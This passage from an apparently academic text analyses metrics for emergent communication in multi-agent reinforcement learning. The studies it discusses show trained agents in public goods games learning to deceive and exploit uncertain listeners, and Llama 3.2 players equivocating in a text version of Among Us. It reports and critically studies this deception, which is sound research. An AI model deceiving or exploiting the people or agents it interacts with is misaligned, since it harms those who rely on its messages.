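Each agent has its own payoff table, and both agents see both tables. In every round, each entry is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. Since the two tables are drawn separately, the agents' interests coincide in some rounds and conflict in others. The game comes in three sizes, with 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent and 4, 6 or 10 symbols to send. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds.

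Each agent is a two-layer neural network with 40, 60 or 100 hidden units, depending on the size of the game. Separate output layers produce the symbol and the action from the same hidden units. Lowe and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE, the reward-based rule described earlier, and added a small bonus for keeping actions and symbols varied. They trained ten pairs for each size of game, from different random seeds, and scored each pair over 1,000 test games.

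### Messages that looked like announcements

The trained agents scored far above agents that sent random symbols, both on speaker consistency (SC), measured as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action, and on context independence:

| Payoff table | SC, trained (nats) | SC, random | Context independence, trained | Context independence, random | Message entropy, trained (nats) | Message entropy, random |
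|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.187 | 0.001 | 0.408 | 0.137 | 1.116 | 1.386 |
| 4×4 | 0.476 | 0.008 | 0.369 | 0.057 | 0.934 | 1.789 |
| 8×8 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.182 | 0.021 | 0.855 | 2.298 |

The SC of random messages is slightly above zero only because the samples are finite. In one pair whose behaviour Lowe and colleagues plotted, agent 2's symbols clearly indicated its next action. A plausible explanation for the scores was also available, since an agent that announces its action is easier to predict, which helps both agents when their interests overlap.

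The random symbols also provided a check on whether the agents were using meaningless symbols as a shared coin toss. They could have done so because both agents see every symbol sent in a round, including their own. This would have linked the sender's symbol to its own action and raised SC, but SC stayed near zero.

The lower message entropy is weaker evidence of communication than the other two scores, though Lowe and colleagues took it as a further sign. In the largest game, the random value of 2.298 is below the maximum of 2.303 by just the shortfall expected when entropy is estimated from 1,000 counts. This suggests that they pooled the symbols from all games before calculating the entropy. If so, a low value shows only that the agents favoured a few symbols. An entropy of 0.855 nats is equivalent to using between two and three of the ten symbols equally often.

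### The same scores with scrambled messages

Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes, one at a time. In one condition, they replaced every message with a random symbol before either agent saw it. In another, they left the message output untrained. In the third, they gave each agent separate networks for speaking and acting:

| Training | SC, 2×2 | SC, 4×4 | SC, 8×8 | Reward, 2×2 | Reward, 4×4 | Reward, 8×8 |
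|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

These scores come from the last 10,000 games of training, which is probably why the top row differs a little from the test scores above.

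Scrambling left SC about the same, so the link between messages and actions didn't depend on the messages being useful. It didn't depend on training the message output either. In the 8×8 game, the untrained output had the highest SC, although the difference from ordinary training (0.686 against 0.541) could be due to chance with ten seeds.

The rewards support the same conclusion. Agents trained with scrambled messages, the control for extra network capacity, earned as much as agents trained with intact messages.

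(The reward of 1.43 in the 2×2 game is surprisingly high. If the payoffs had a variance of 3, agents that always chose the pair of actions with the best total would average only 1.26 each. The payoffs may have had a standard deviation of 3 instead. This wouldn't affect the comparison between conditions.)

### A measure of influence with a constant added

To test listening directly, Lowe and colleagues calculated the causal influence of communication (CIC), which measures how much changing the message changes the listener's action probabilities. They used 1,000 test games and five seeds. The last column below subtracts the published minimum from the published average:

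| Payoff table | Minimum CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the minimum | Average above the minimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% | 0.022 |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% | 0.005 |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% | 0.000 |

Lowe and colleagues describe the minimum as the value CIC takes when changing the message has no effect. But Algorithm 1 as printed gives 0 in that case, as it did for the listener that ignores messages and follows the weather. The published minima are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the numbers of symbols. The published averages therefore seem to contain a constant unrelated to influence. Ranking the games by these averages would give the wrong order, since the 8×8 game has the highest CIC and the least influence.

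At least two programming errors would produce such a constant. Averaging over the messages in line 6 of the algorithm, instead of summing over them, would add exactly the logarithm of the number of symbols. So would omitting p(m) from the numerator in line 7, if all symbols had equal weight. The released code should show whether either error occurred.

More importantly, it would also show how the symbols were weighted. If the weights were equal, an average of 0.000 nats in the 8×8 game means that the listeners ignored the messages. If the weights came from the speaker's own policy, as Algorithm 1 specifies, even a listener that followed every message would score close to zero whenever the payoffs determined which symbol the speaker would send. The agents earned the same rewards when the messages were scrambled, and this result doesn't depend on the weighting. It shows that the agents gained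 nothing from listening, but they may still have listened.

In the 2×2 game, the messages probably did have some effect. About 11% of games were more than 2% above the minimum. If all the influence was in those games, it averaged 0.2 nats per game, about the same as for the earlier listener that went to the opera with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B. The cut-off is also fairly loose, since 2% of 1.386 is 0.028 nats, which allows the message to shift the listener's action probabilities by up to 12 percentage points on average. Lowe and colleagues reasonably conclude that most messages had no effect, but a few of these listeners' decisions may have depended heavily on the message.

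Comparing CIC between papers requires checking whether each formula includes the constant. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) prints a formula that gives zero when messages have no influence, and applies it to a Guide that sends messages to a Learner navigating a simulated world. In all but one of the levels, CIC tended to fall as the Learner trained, which the study attributes to the Learner needing less guidance as it became more confident. The Guide was already trained, so it is less likely that CIC fell because the Guide became more reliable.

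### How shared features link messages to actions

Lowe and colleagues trace the high SC to the hidden units that the action and message outputs share. Each output layer is linear, so it can only separate situations with flat boundaries in the space of hidden-unit values. For the agent to choose the opera under some payoffs and the fight under others, the network has to learn hidden values that put the two kinds of situation in different regions. The message output layer has its own boundaries in the same space. Even with random weights, those boundaries are likely to separate the two regions to some extent, so different symbols will tend to go with different actions.

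Suppose training makes one hidden unit equal 1 when the agent is going to the opera and 0 when it is going to the fight. An untrained message output might have a weight of 2 from this unit to symbol A and −1 to symbol B. Applying softmax to the resulting scores gives A a probability of 0.95 before the opera and 0.5 before the fight. If the agent goes to each place equally often, its SC is 0.145 nats, even though it was never trained to signal.

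To look for this sorting in the trained agents, Lowe and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer's activations for 100 random 2×2 games, reduced to three dimensions. The games were grouped by the agent's action in the shared network, but not in a network used only for messages.

The strongest test of the explanation is to give speaking and acting separate networks, and the results show that shared features account for most of the SC but not all of it. Lowe and colleagues write that SC "completely disappears" with separate networks. This is true of the 8×8 game, where 0.020 is about one standard error from zero. But in the 4×4 game, SC was still 0.124, roughly a quarter of its ordinary value and more than ten standard errors above zero. The 0.028 in the 2×2 game is also too high to be chance.

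The paper doesn't explain the remainder. Messages and actions may both depend on the same payoffs, which could link them even if the networks share nothing. An agent's action may also depend on the symbol it has just sent, since that symbol is among its inputs. Training agents with separate networks and scrambled messages would help to decide between these explanations. If SC stayed at 0.124, the payoffs would be the more likely source, because the agents would no longer see the symbols they had sent.

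### What the messages added to the payoffs

If a speaker's symbols predict its action, a listener could learn to exploit them, even if they became predictive by accident. To find out why this didn't happen, Lowe and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to predict the other agent's action from either the listener's inputs or its last hidden layer. The probes predicted the action about as well without the other agent's message as with it.

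The messages were therefore largely redundant. A listener that sees both payoff tables can work out what the speaker is likely to do, and the speaker's symbol mostly reflects the same payoffs. SC doesn't capture this redundancy because it compares the speaker's action with the symbol alone. An agent that announces "I'm going to the opera" gets the same SC whether or not its partner already expects it to go there.

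### Fixed payoffs and repeated games

Lowe and colleagues also trained agents on games whose payoffs never changed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earned 1.001 on average, about the reward for mutual defection, although mutual cooperation would have given each 3. In the Battle of the Sexes, the average reward was 1.5, with a published error of ±0.316. One agent's rewards would give that error if it earned 2 in five runs and 1 in the other five, so the agents apparently settled on the opera about as often as on the fight.

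SC was 0.000 in both games, where each agent always took the same action. In zero-sum games, the agents cycled through their actions but still did not communicate. SC was 0.011 in Matching Pennies, a standard zero-sum game. Over 20 randomly drawn fixed tables of each size, SC averaged between 0.000 and 0.015.

A further experiment brought back the changing payoffs and gave the agents a memory of the last five rounds. It used A2C, a training method that here took the rewards of several later rounds into account. SC fell in the larger games but followed a similar pattern:

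| Training, with memory | SC, 2×2 | SC, 4×4 | SC, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.169 | 0.130 | 0.269 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Separate networks | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.000 |

With separate networks, SC was close to zero in every game, including the 4×4 game. These results fit the shared-features explanation better than the main experiment's results do.

### How far the result extends

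Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same thing could happen whenever an agent's message and action outputs share layers, which is common in reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that it happens often. They saw similar behaviour when the agents spoke simultaneously and when only one of them spoke. But the evidence comes from matrix games and one basic network design, and the listener could see nearly everything relevant to the speaker's choice. In Treasure Hunt or the digit game, the speaker knows something the listener can't see, so a message that reflects that knowledge would be worth learning to use.

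They also summarised which measures are sufficient for signalling or listening (a positive result is enough to show it) and which are necessary (it can't occur without a positive result). Asterisks mark the entries that Lowe and colleagues supported with an experiment or a counterexample:

| Measure | Sufficient for signalling | Necessary for signalling | Sufficient for listening | Necessary for listening |
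|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency (SC) | Yes | No | No* | No |
| Context independence | Yes | No | No* | No |
| Message entropy | No | No | No* | No |
| Instantaneous coordination (IC) | No | No | Yes | No* |
| Message input norm above zero | No | No | No* | Yes |
| Higher reward with a channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inspecting messages by eye | Yes | Yes | No* | No |
| Causal influence (CIC) | No | No* | Yes | Yes |

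The first "Yes" for SC is correct, but only because positive signalling requires just a statistical link, which the agents with untrained message outputs have. SC is therefore enough to establish positive signalling, but it is not evidence that the agents are trying to inform each other or that training rewarded them for doing so.

Three other entries in the table seem too generous. Earlier counterexamples showed that IC isn't sufficient for listening and that CIC, with the weights in Algorithm 1, isn't necessary for it. Inspection of sample messages by eye can't be necessary for signalling either, because a person could easily miss a code that changes with the payoffs. The table is more reliable on what SC and context independence fail to show, since the experiment tested that directly.

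### Robots that could already find the food

In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) varied how much the listener already knew. Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots, had to find a patch of food in a square arena one metre across. Each robot could detect the food only by driving over it. It could also emit a one-bit signal, and its partner sensed only the signal's direction and strength. A genetic algorithm selected the robots' networks over 150 generations, based only on how long the pair spent on the food.

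In one run, the robots also received a compass, two extra inputs that gave the direction and proximity of the food. Signalling fell below 1.5% of steps by generation 65 and stopped entirely by generation 90. The robots drove almost straight to the food and spent 93% of their time there.

Without the compass, three runs performed about equally well but in different ways. To see whether the robots relied on the signal, Montes-Gonzalez tested the best network from each run in 100 new episodes, with the signal intact, switched off, or arriving from a random direction. The scores are the share of time spent on the food:

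| Run | Emits on food | Emits off food | Signal intact | Switched off | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, signals when on the food | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| 2, never signals | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| 3, signals nearly all the time | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |
| With compass | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.928 |

Montes-Gonzalez acknowledges that the score in run 3 may have dropped so much with the signal off partly because the input was unfamiliar, but the random direction also cut the score sharply.

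Montes-Gonzalez concludes that communication depends on the value of the information it carries. This is plausible, since a robot with a compass has little left to learn from its partner. But one of the three runs without a compass was also silent, and so was one of three further runs in a larger arena. So one silent run with the compass would not be very surprising even if the compass had no effect on signalling. Several more silent runs with the compass would make the case much stronger.

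If the result holds up, it raises the question of why redundant messages in the matrix games continued to carry information. The robots' networks also use shared hidden units for moving and signalling, so shared features don't always produce informative signals. The bonus that Lowe and colleagues gave their agents for varied messages might explain the difference, because it discouraged them from settling on a single symbol. The robots' selection didn't reward variety, so a robot with no use for its signal could stay silent. Training the matrix-game agents without the bonus would show whether it kept their unused messages informative.

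## What the scores show when a listener is misled

Lowe and colleagues' listeners neither gained nor lost from informative messages. But a listener can also end up worse off by acting on a message. Speaker consistency (SC) and instantaneous coordination (IC) can't detect this, because they take into account only messages and actions, not rewards.

### Four speakers and one trusting listener

This small example is based on the public goods game in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023). Two agents have 4 coins each. Each agent either cooperates by putting all its coins into a shared pot or defects by keeping them. The game multiplies the pot by some factor and splits it equally between the two agents, regardless of who contributed.

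Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 or 3.5, with equal probability, and only the speaker knows which. The payoffs are:

| Multiplier | Both cooperate | Only the listener cooperates | Only the speaker cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 each | Listener 1, speaker 5 | Listener 5, speaker 1 | 4 each |
| 3.5 | 14 each | Listener 7, speaker 11 | Listener 11, speaker 7 | 4 each |

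Cooperating costs an agent 3 coins at 0.5 and gains it 3 at 3.5, whatever the other agent does, so the speaker cooperates only at 3.5. The listener cooperates only when it hears "high". Without messages, the listener would average 7.5 coins whether it always cooperated (14 at 3.5 and 1 at 0.5) or always defected (11 at 3.5 and 4 at 0.5).

Here is how it does with four different speakers:

| Speaker | SC (nats) | IC (nats) | Listener's payoff | Speaker's payoff |
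|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.693 | 0.693 | 9 | 9 |
| Inverted: "low" at 3.5, "high" at 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 6 | 6 |
| Always "high" | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| "High" at 3.5 and half the time at 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.562 | 8.25 | 9.25 |

The honest and inverted speakers get identical scores because swapping the labels doesn't change the result of either formula. But the inverted speaker's listener does the wrong thing in every round. If the listener learned to reverse the messages, its payoff would rise from 6 to 9 and the scores would stay the same.

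The inverted speaker also hurts itself, so training is unlikely to produce it. The profitable lie is to always say "high", which earns the speaker 9.5 coins, more than honesty does. This lie also reduces both scores to zero, the same as for a channel that nobody uses. Replaying a round with "low" in place of "high" would show that the listener follows the message, but only if the investigator gives some weight to a message this speaker never sends.

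With the fourth speaker, IC is well above SC because the listener follows every message, while the messages track the speaker's own action only loosely. This gap is a warning sign and a reason to check the payoffs, but it doesn't prove deception. For example, a generous speaker that always reports the multiplier truthfully and cooperates in every round has an SC of 0, because its action never varies, and an IC of 0.693. That is the largest possible gap, yet the listener earns 9.5 coins, more than with any speaker in the table. The inverted speaker does the most harm, even though its IC and SC are equal.

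The scores also fall as the deceiver improves. If the speaker lies in a fraction q of the rounds at 0.5, the listener averages 9 − 1.5q coins and the speaker 9 + 0.5q. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers SC from 0.216 to 0.036 and IC from 0.562 to 0.199. Someone following these two scores during training might think the agents were abandoning the channel.

### Adding the listener's payoff

The scores do not compare the listener's payoff with and without messages, either overall or in each situation. A listener is misled when its response to a message earns it less in that situation than the response it would have made if correctly informed. In this game, a correctly informed listener earns 14 at 3.5 and 4 at 0.5.

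| Speaker | Listener's payoff at 3.5 | Listener's payoff at 0.5 | Average gain over no messages | Rounds in which it is misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 14 | 4 | +1.5 | 0% |
| Inverted | 11 | 1 | −1.5 | 100% |
| Always "high" | 14 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| "High" at 3.5 and half the time at 0.5 | 14 | 2.5 | +0.75 | 25% |

The last row shows why it helps to look at situations separately. The listener is better off with this speaker than with no speaker, so it should keep listening, even though the speaker misleads it in a quarter of all rounds. Checking only the average would miss these lies, but an investigator who looked only at the lies might wrongly advise the listener to ignore the speaker.

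An investigator can estimate the payoff without messages by scrambling the messages between rounds or by training agents without a channel. In this example, scrambling gives a payoff of 7.5 for all four speakers, since any response unrelated to the multiplier earns that much. The two methods can give different results in more complex games, because training without a channel also lets the speaker's actions change. The listener's payoff then reflects that change as well as the loss of messages.

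### Public goods games with trained agents

Orzan and colleagues trained agents on four multipliers, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, one of which was drawn each round. An agent earns more by defecting at the lower two and by cooperating at the upper two. Only 1.5 creates a real dilemma, because each agent does better by keeping its coins but both would earn 6 instead of 4 if they cooperated. The multipliers average 2, so an agent that knew nothing about the current one would expect the same number of coins from either action.

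An uncertain agent sees the multiplier with random noise added. In some runs it also has a statistical model, fitted to everything it has seen so far, that estimates which multiplier the agent faces. The agents learn by REINFORCE for 500 epochs, with the signalling and listening biases of Eccles and colleagues added to training. The published cooperation rates are averages over 80 runs.

When both agents were slightly uncertain (noise of σ = 0.5) and both could send messages, communication increased cooperation. At a multiplier of 1.5, cooperation rose from 0.20 to 0.54 without the statistical model and from 0.16 to 0.65 with it. Agents with perfect information cooperated less, at 0.32 with messages and 0.02 without. Orzan and colleagues leave this result for further study.

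The cooperation rates determine an agent's average payoff. With multiplier f, an agent earns 2f coins for each agent that cooperates, plus 4 if it keeps its own coins. For the equally uncertain agents with the model, messages raised the average payoff over the four multipliers from 7.67 coins to 8.09. Without the model, messages made almost no difference (7.67 and 7.72).

The result was very different when one agent knew the multiplier, the other was very uncertain (σ = 2), and only the informed agent could speak. These are the rates for listeners without the statistical model, with the payoffs calculated from them:

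| Multiplier | Listener cooperates, no messages | Listener cooperates, messages | Listener's payoff, no messages | Listener's payoff, messages | Speaker's payoff, no messages | Speaker's payoff, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 3.49 | 1.24 | 4.17 | 4.68 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 3.67 | 3.55 | 5.07 | 6.71 |
| 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 9.61 | 9.42 | 8.05 | 9.74 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 13.40 | 13.21 | 12.60 | 13.49 |
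| Average | 0.49 | 0.96 | 7.54 | 6.86 | 7.47 | 8.66 |

The listener earned less with messages than without them at every multiplier, although Orzan and colleagues conclude that messages helped it at the upper two (2.5 and 3.5), where it recovered the best strategy, and let the speaker exploit it at the lower two. Cooperating more did raise the listener's payoff at the upper two, but the speaker cooperated slightly less there than it had without a channel (about 0.9 instead of 1), which lowered the listener's payoff by a larger amount. Over all four multipliers, about three quarters of the listener's loss came from changes in its own actions and the rest from changes in the speaker's.

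Orzan and colleagues also measured SC and IC, as mutual information, and plotted them over training without giving values in the text. IC was higher here than in their other two-player conditions. They interpreted the low SC as a sign that the speaker wasn't acting in line with its messages, and Grossi, Orzan and colleagues also note low SC alongside the deception in their slides for *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*. The speaker cooperated in about half of all rounds, so the low score can't be explained by an action that never varied. Low SC alone would also fit the generous speaker, but the payoffs rule this out.

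The cooperation rates also limit IC. A listener that cooperates 96% of the time has an action entropy of about 0.16 nats, so if these rates describe the end of training, average IC was at most that high by then, less than a quarter of what the honest speaker's listener scores. The trained speaker's effect on its listener had come close to that of the speaker that always says "high".

Giving the listener the statistical model partly protected it. It cooperated 47% of the time at 0.5 instead of 95%, and messages lowered its average payoff only from 7.40 to 7.27. With three players, two of them uncertain, the model instead raised the uncertain agents' cooperation at 0.5 from 0.54 to 0.77, so the protection may be specific to the two-player game.

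The three-player games also show that comparing payoffs with and without a channel can overstate the benefit of listening. Without the model, the uncertain agents averaged 8.2 coins with no channel and 9.5 with one, but the gain came from the other two agents cooperating more. Changes in an uncertain agent's own actions contributed −0.06 coins. One of the other two was the informed agent, which had cooperated only 67% of the time at a multiplier of 5.5 when there was no channel, even though cooperating always pays at that multiplier. To measure how much a listener gains from listening, the investigator has to hold the other agents' behaviour fixed.

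The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), reports the same two main findings. Communication can increase the whole group's cooperation when all agents are equally uncertain, but when some agents are more uncertain than others, the informed agents learn to deceive and exploit the uncertain ones.

### Does influence have to help the listener?

Jaques and colleagues gave an argument that seems to rule out this outcome. They accept that an agent might influence others through its physical actions without helping them. They think messages are different because a listener can ignore them, and because the part of the listener's network that chooses actions is trained only on the game's reward. That part will learn to respond to a message only if the message contains something that helps it earn more reward. They therefore hypothesised that influential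 messages must give the listener useful information.

To test this, they compared how much agents were influenced with how much reward those agents earned across 100 experimental conditions with different training settings and random seeds. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. If these are ordinary linear correlations, influence accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

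The result is in the direction the argument predicts, but the conditions compared also differed in other ways. Settings that help agents learn well could produce both more responsive listeners and higher rewards, even if responding to messages did not increase reward. Scrambling the messages to the most influenced agents and measuring how much reward they lost would be a more direct test.

The argument is also weaker than it seems, because training favours responses that earn more on average, and these can still harm the listener when the speaker has something to gain. A listener facing the speaker that lies in half of the rounds at 0.5 earns 8.25 coins by following the messages and 7.5 by ignoring them. Training would therefore teach it to follow them, and it would still be misled in a quarter of all rounds.

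Jaques and colleagues expect speakers to be honest because a speaker that lies loses influence, but they caution that this reasoning may not hold in one-shot interactions.

Cheap-talk theory deals with the one-shot case. In the model of Sobel and Crawford, described at the start, how much the sender reveals depends on how far its interests differ from the receiver's. In their worked example, the sender observes a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for numbers below 0.3 and one for numbers above. The receiver responds with the middle of the indicated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no sender gains by sending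 the other message. Once the amount reaches 0.25, the only equilibrium is babbling.

In theory, information falls in steps as common interest decreases. Jaques and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that information is proportional to common interest, which is inexact but right as a general idea.

In the example with two multipliers, the theory predicts no communication. The speaker gains from the listener's cooperation at both multipliers (1 coin at 0.5 and 7 at 3.5), so if one message made cooperation more likely, the speaker would always send it, and it would stop carrying information. So neither the honest speaker nor the one that lies half the time is in equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to all four multipliers in the two-player experiments.

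The theory and the work of Jaques and colleagues both imply that a listener shouldn't keep losing from a channel it can ignore. When interests conflict, messages should therefore have no effect rather than deceive the listener. In the unequally uncertain pairs, however, the listener kept cooperating and earned less than it did without messages. It also did poorly on the measure it was trained on. Orzan and colleagues divided each payoff by the largest one possible at that multiplier, and on this scale the listener's score fell from 0.79 without messages to 0.66 with them. Given the speaker's behavior, the listener would have scored 0.76 by always defecting.

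One explanation is the listening bias, which gives its full reward to a listener that cooperates after every message and would defect after a blank one, even if it doesn't distinguish one message from another. Jaques and colleagues' argument assumes that the listener is trained only on the game's reward, which isn't true when this bias is added. The listener may also have needed more than 500 epochs to learn distrust. The one-shot caveat explains less than it may seem to, because although the agents can't remember a lie from one round to the next, the same two networks train together throughout, so the listener's weights could adapt to a speaker that keeps lying.

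These experiments show that training can leave a listener worse off for listening, but not that this would happen to a listener trained on the game's reward alone. Repeating the unequal condition without the listening bias would largely settle that question.

### Untrue messages that help

In the public goods examples, the speaker's false messages cost the listener coins, but false messages don't have to be harmful. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated speakers whose goal was to help the listener, and these speakers often said false things to do so.

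The game has nine objects, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours. Each shape and colour has a value, and the reward for an object is the sum of its two values. The listener has to choose one of three of these objects without knowing any values. The speaker knows all the values but can make only one claim, such as "circles are worth 2", which the listener takes literally. If circles are worth 1 but the best of the three objects is a circle, this exaggeration makes the listener more likely to choose it.

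Sumers and colleagues compared three speakers over all 84 possible sets of three objects. The last column gives the listener's average reward if it holds on to its new belief and chooses from other sets:

| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Reward from this set | Reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To give accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| To get the best object chosen | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
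| To maximise expected reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The two speakers that took the listener's choice into account told the truth about a third of the time and more than doubled the listener's reward. Their false claims did a little harm later, when the listener applied a false belief to other objects. The comparison favors these speakers partly because the accurate speaker was a weak baseline. It picked true claims at random, and many of them had no bearing on the three objects in question.

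When the speakers considered all nine objects instead of three, they became more truthful (44% and 53%), and the listener's reward across all sets rose to 0.75 and 0.95. A version of the reward-maximising speaker that always sent its best message was always truthful, and the listener's reward rose to 1.28. The incentive to say false things came largely from considering only the listener's current choice and ignoring later ones.

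Whether messages are true and whether they help therefore need separate tests, and the test of helpfulness has to cover more than one round. A test that measured only the payoff from the current choice would have rated the exaggerating speakers as better. However, these results come from simulations in which the listener believes everything it hears. A listener that had learned how the speaker exaggerates would discount its claims, and might then avoid the later losses too.

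### Language models playing Among Us

When agents use ordinary language, a speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for this in 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. Each game had four to eight players, all run by the language model Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or by voting out all the impostors. The impostors know who they are, kill crewmates, and win once there are as many of them as crewmates. Players talk only in meetings, which end with a vote on whom to eject.

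Another language model, Gemini, sorted the utterances into three kinds of deception. Falsification is stating something false, concealment is leaving out a relevant fact, and equivocation is misleading through vague but technically true statements. On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, and two human coders agreed 73% of the time. Over three runs on the full set, Gemini gave 87% of utterances the same label each time.

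Equivocation made up 91.2% of the utterances coded as deceptive, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, with the rest unclassifiable. Milkowski and Weninger don't state in the text what share of all utterances was deceptive. This is hard to judge because the coding scheme has no category for honest speech, and they report the same categories for crewmates, who have no role to hide. A crewmate that says "I was near Storage but didn't really see anything" may just be vague. The 91.2% is good evidence that outright lies were rare, but much weaker evidence that the agents were being evasive on purpose.

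Equivocation was also more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk. If frequency means utterances per game, the extra talk would produce the same correlation.

They found no reliable link between deception and winning. The mix of deception types was about the same in games won and lost (93.4% and 90.5% equivocation), and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.22). In a regression predicting wins from the number of deceptive utterances of each type, no type had a significant effect. The odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, meaning that more equivocation was not associated with more or fewer wins. For falsification it was 0.82, so lying may have reduced the chance of winning, but there were so few lies that the estimate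 is very uncertain.

Votes are a more direct measure than wins of whether a listener was misled. Impostors won most games anyway, and a statement might change one crewmate's vote without affecting the result. An investigator could return to the moment before a vote, replace an impostor's denial with a neutral remark or with the truth, and have the same crewmate vote again many times with the rest of its prompt unchanged. If the denial made the crewmate less likely to vote against the impostor, the denial misled it.

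## Whether a high score shows that a signal means something

An impostor's "I was in Storage" is either true or false, because the English words had meanings before the game began. An invented symbol has no meaning in advance, so any meaning it has must come from how the agents use it. Someone who sees a high score might draw any of these conclusions:

- The symbol correlates with something, such as what the speaker saw or is about to do.
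- The listener uses the symbol when it chooses its action.
- The symbol has content that can be true or false, so sending it in the wrong situation would be an error.

Speaker consistency (SC), context independence and the trajectory variant provide evidence of correlation, while causal influence of communication (CIC) and scrambling provide evidence of use. Instantaneous coordination (IC) is evidence of use only if nothing else links the message to the listener's action. None of these measures tests for content directly, and philosophers disagree about whether content requires anything beyond correlation and use.

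### How arbitrary signals acquire a use

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard model of signaling in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world but can only send signals. A receiver sees only the signals but can act, and both gain if the act suits the state. Godfrey-Smith (2012) explains in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that rational agents can sustain such a system, and that its signals seem to have at least rudimentary meaning. But Lewis's agents already had thoughts about the world, so the model took some meaning for granted. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce the same systems in much simpler agents.

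Simple learning can do so too. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes this learning with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls marked with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls marked with acts. Each agent draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and sends the signal or performs the act marked on it. If the act suits the state, both agents put their ball back with another of the same kind, which makes the same choices more likely next time. An early success by chance with signal A in state 1 can therefore grow into a convention.

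This doesn't always happen. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) notes that when one state is much more common than the other, simulated populations often end up ignoring signals and doing whatever suits the common state.

### Information about states and about acts

For Skyrms, a signal has content if it changes the probabilities of states. The information that message m carries about state s is

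ln [ P(s | m) / P(s) ],

and the information it carries about an act a is ln [ P(a | m) / P(a) ]. "Changes" here means only that the probability given the message differs from the probability without it.

The public goods speaker that always sends "high" at a multiplier of 3.5, and half the time at 0.5, is a convenient example. Both multipliers start with a probability of 0.5. After "high", the probability of 3.5 is 2/3 and that of 0.5 is 1/3. After "low", the multiplier is certainly 0.5. The trusting listener follows the message, so it cooperates in 75% of rounds. In nats, the messages carry this information:

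| Message | About 3.5 | About 0.5 | About cooperating | About defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.288 | −0.405 | 0.288 | −∞ |
| "Low" | −∞ | 0.693 | −∞ | 1.386 |

Minus infinity means the message rules out the state or act. The average over all rounds is 0.216 nats for states and 0.562 for acts. These match this speaker's earlier SC and IC scores (SC matches because the speaker's own action follows the multiplier). The scores are therefore averages of Skyrms's quantities, and on his view a high score shows that the messages have some kind of content.

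A signal's content is the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities. *The flow of information in signaling games* presents this as a generalisation of the usual philosophical idea of a proposition. "Low" rules out 3.5, so the sentence "the multiplier is 0.5" can express its content. "High" rules out neither multiplier, so its content is only a shift in the odds between them.

A message can carry information about an act without affecting it, as in the weather example. *Signals that make a difference* raises this kind of objection to Skyrms's measure, arguing that signals can help explain their own origin and stability only if they make a difference to acts. CIC is meant to measure that difference.

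### Reports and instructions

"Low" carries information about both the multiplier and the listener's act, so an observer could read it as a report ("the multiplier is 0.5") or as an instruction ("keep your coins"). *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* describes signals in Lewis's games as hybrids of the two, and credits Lewis with noticing this. Godfrey-Smith prefers the term "instructions" to "information about acts", because a receiver has no use for learning how the probabilities of its own acts have changed.

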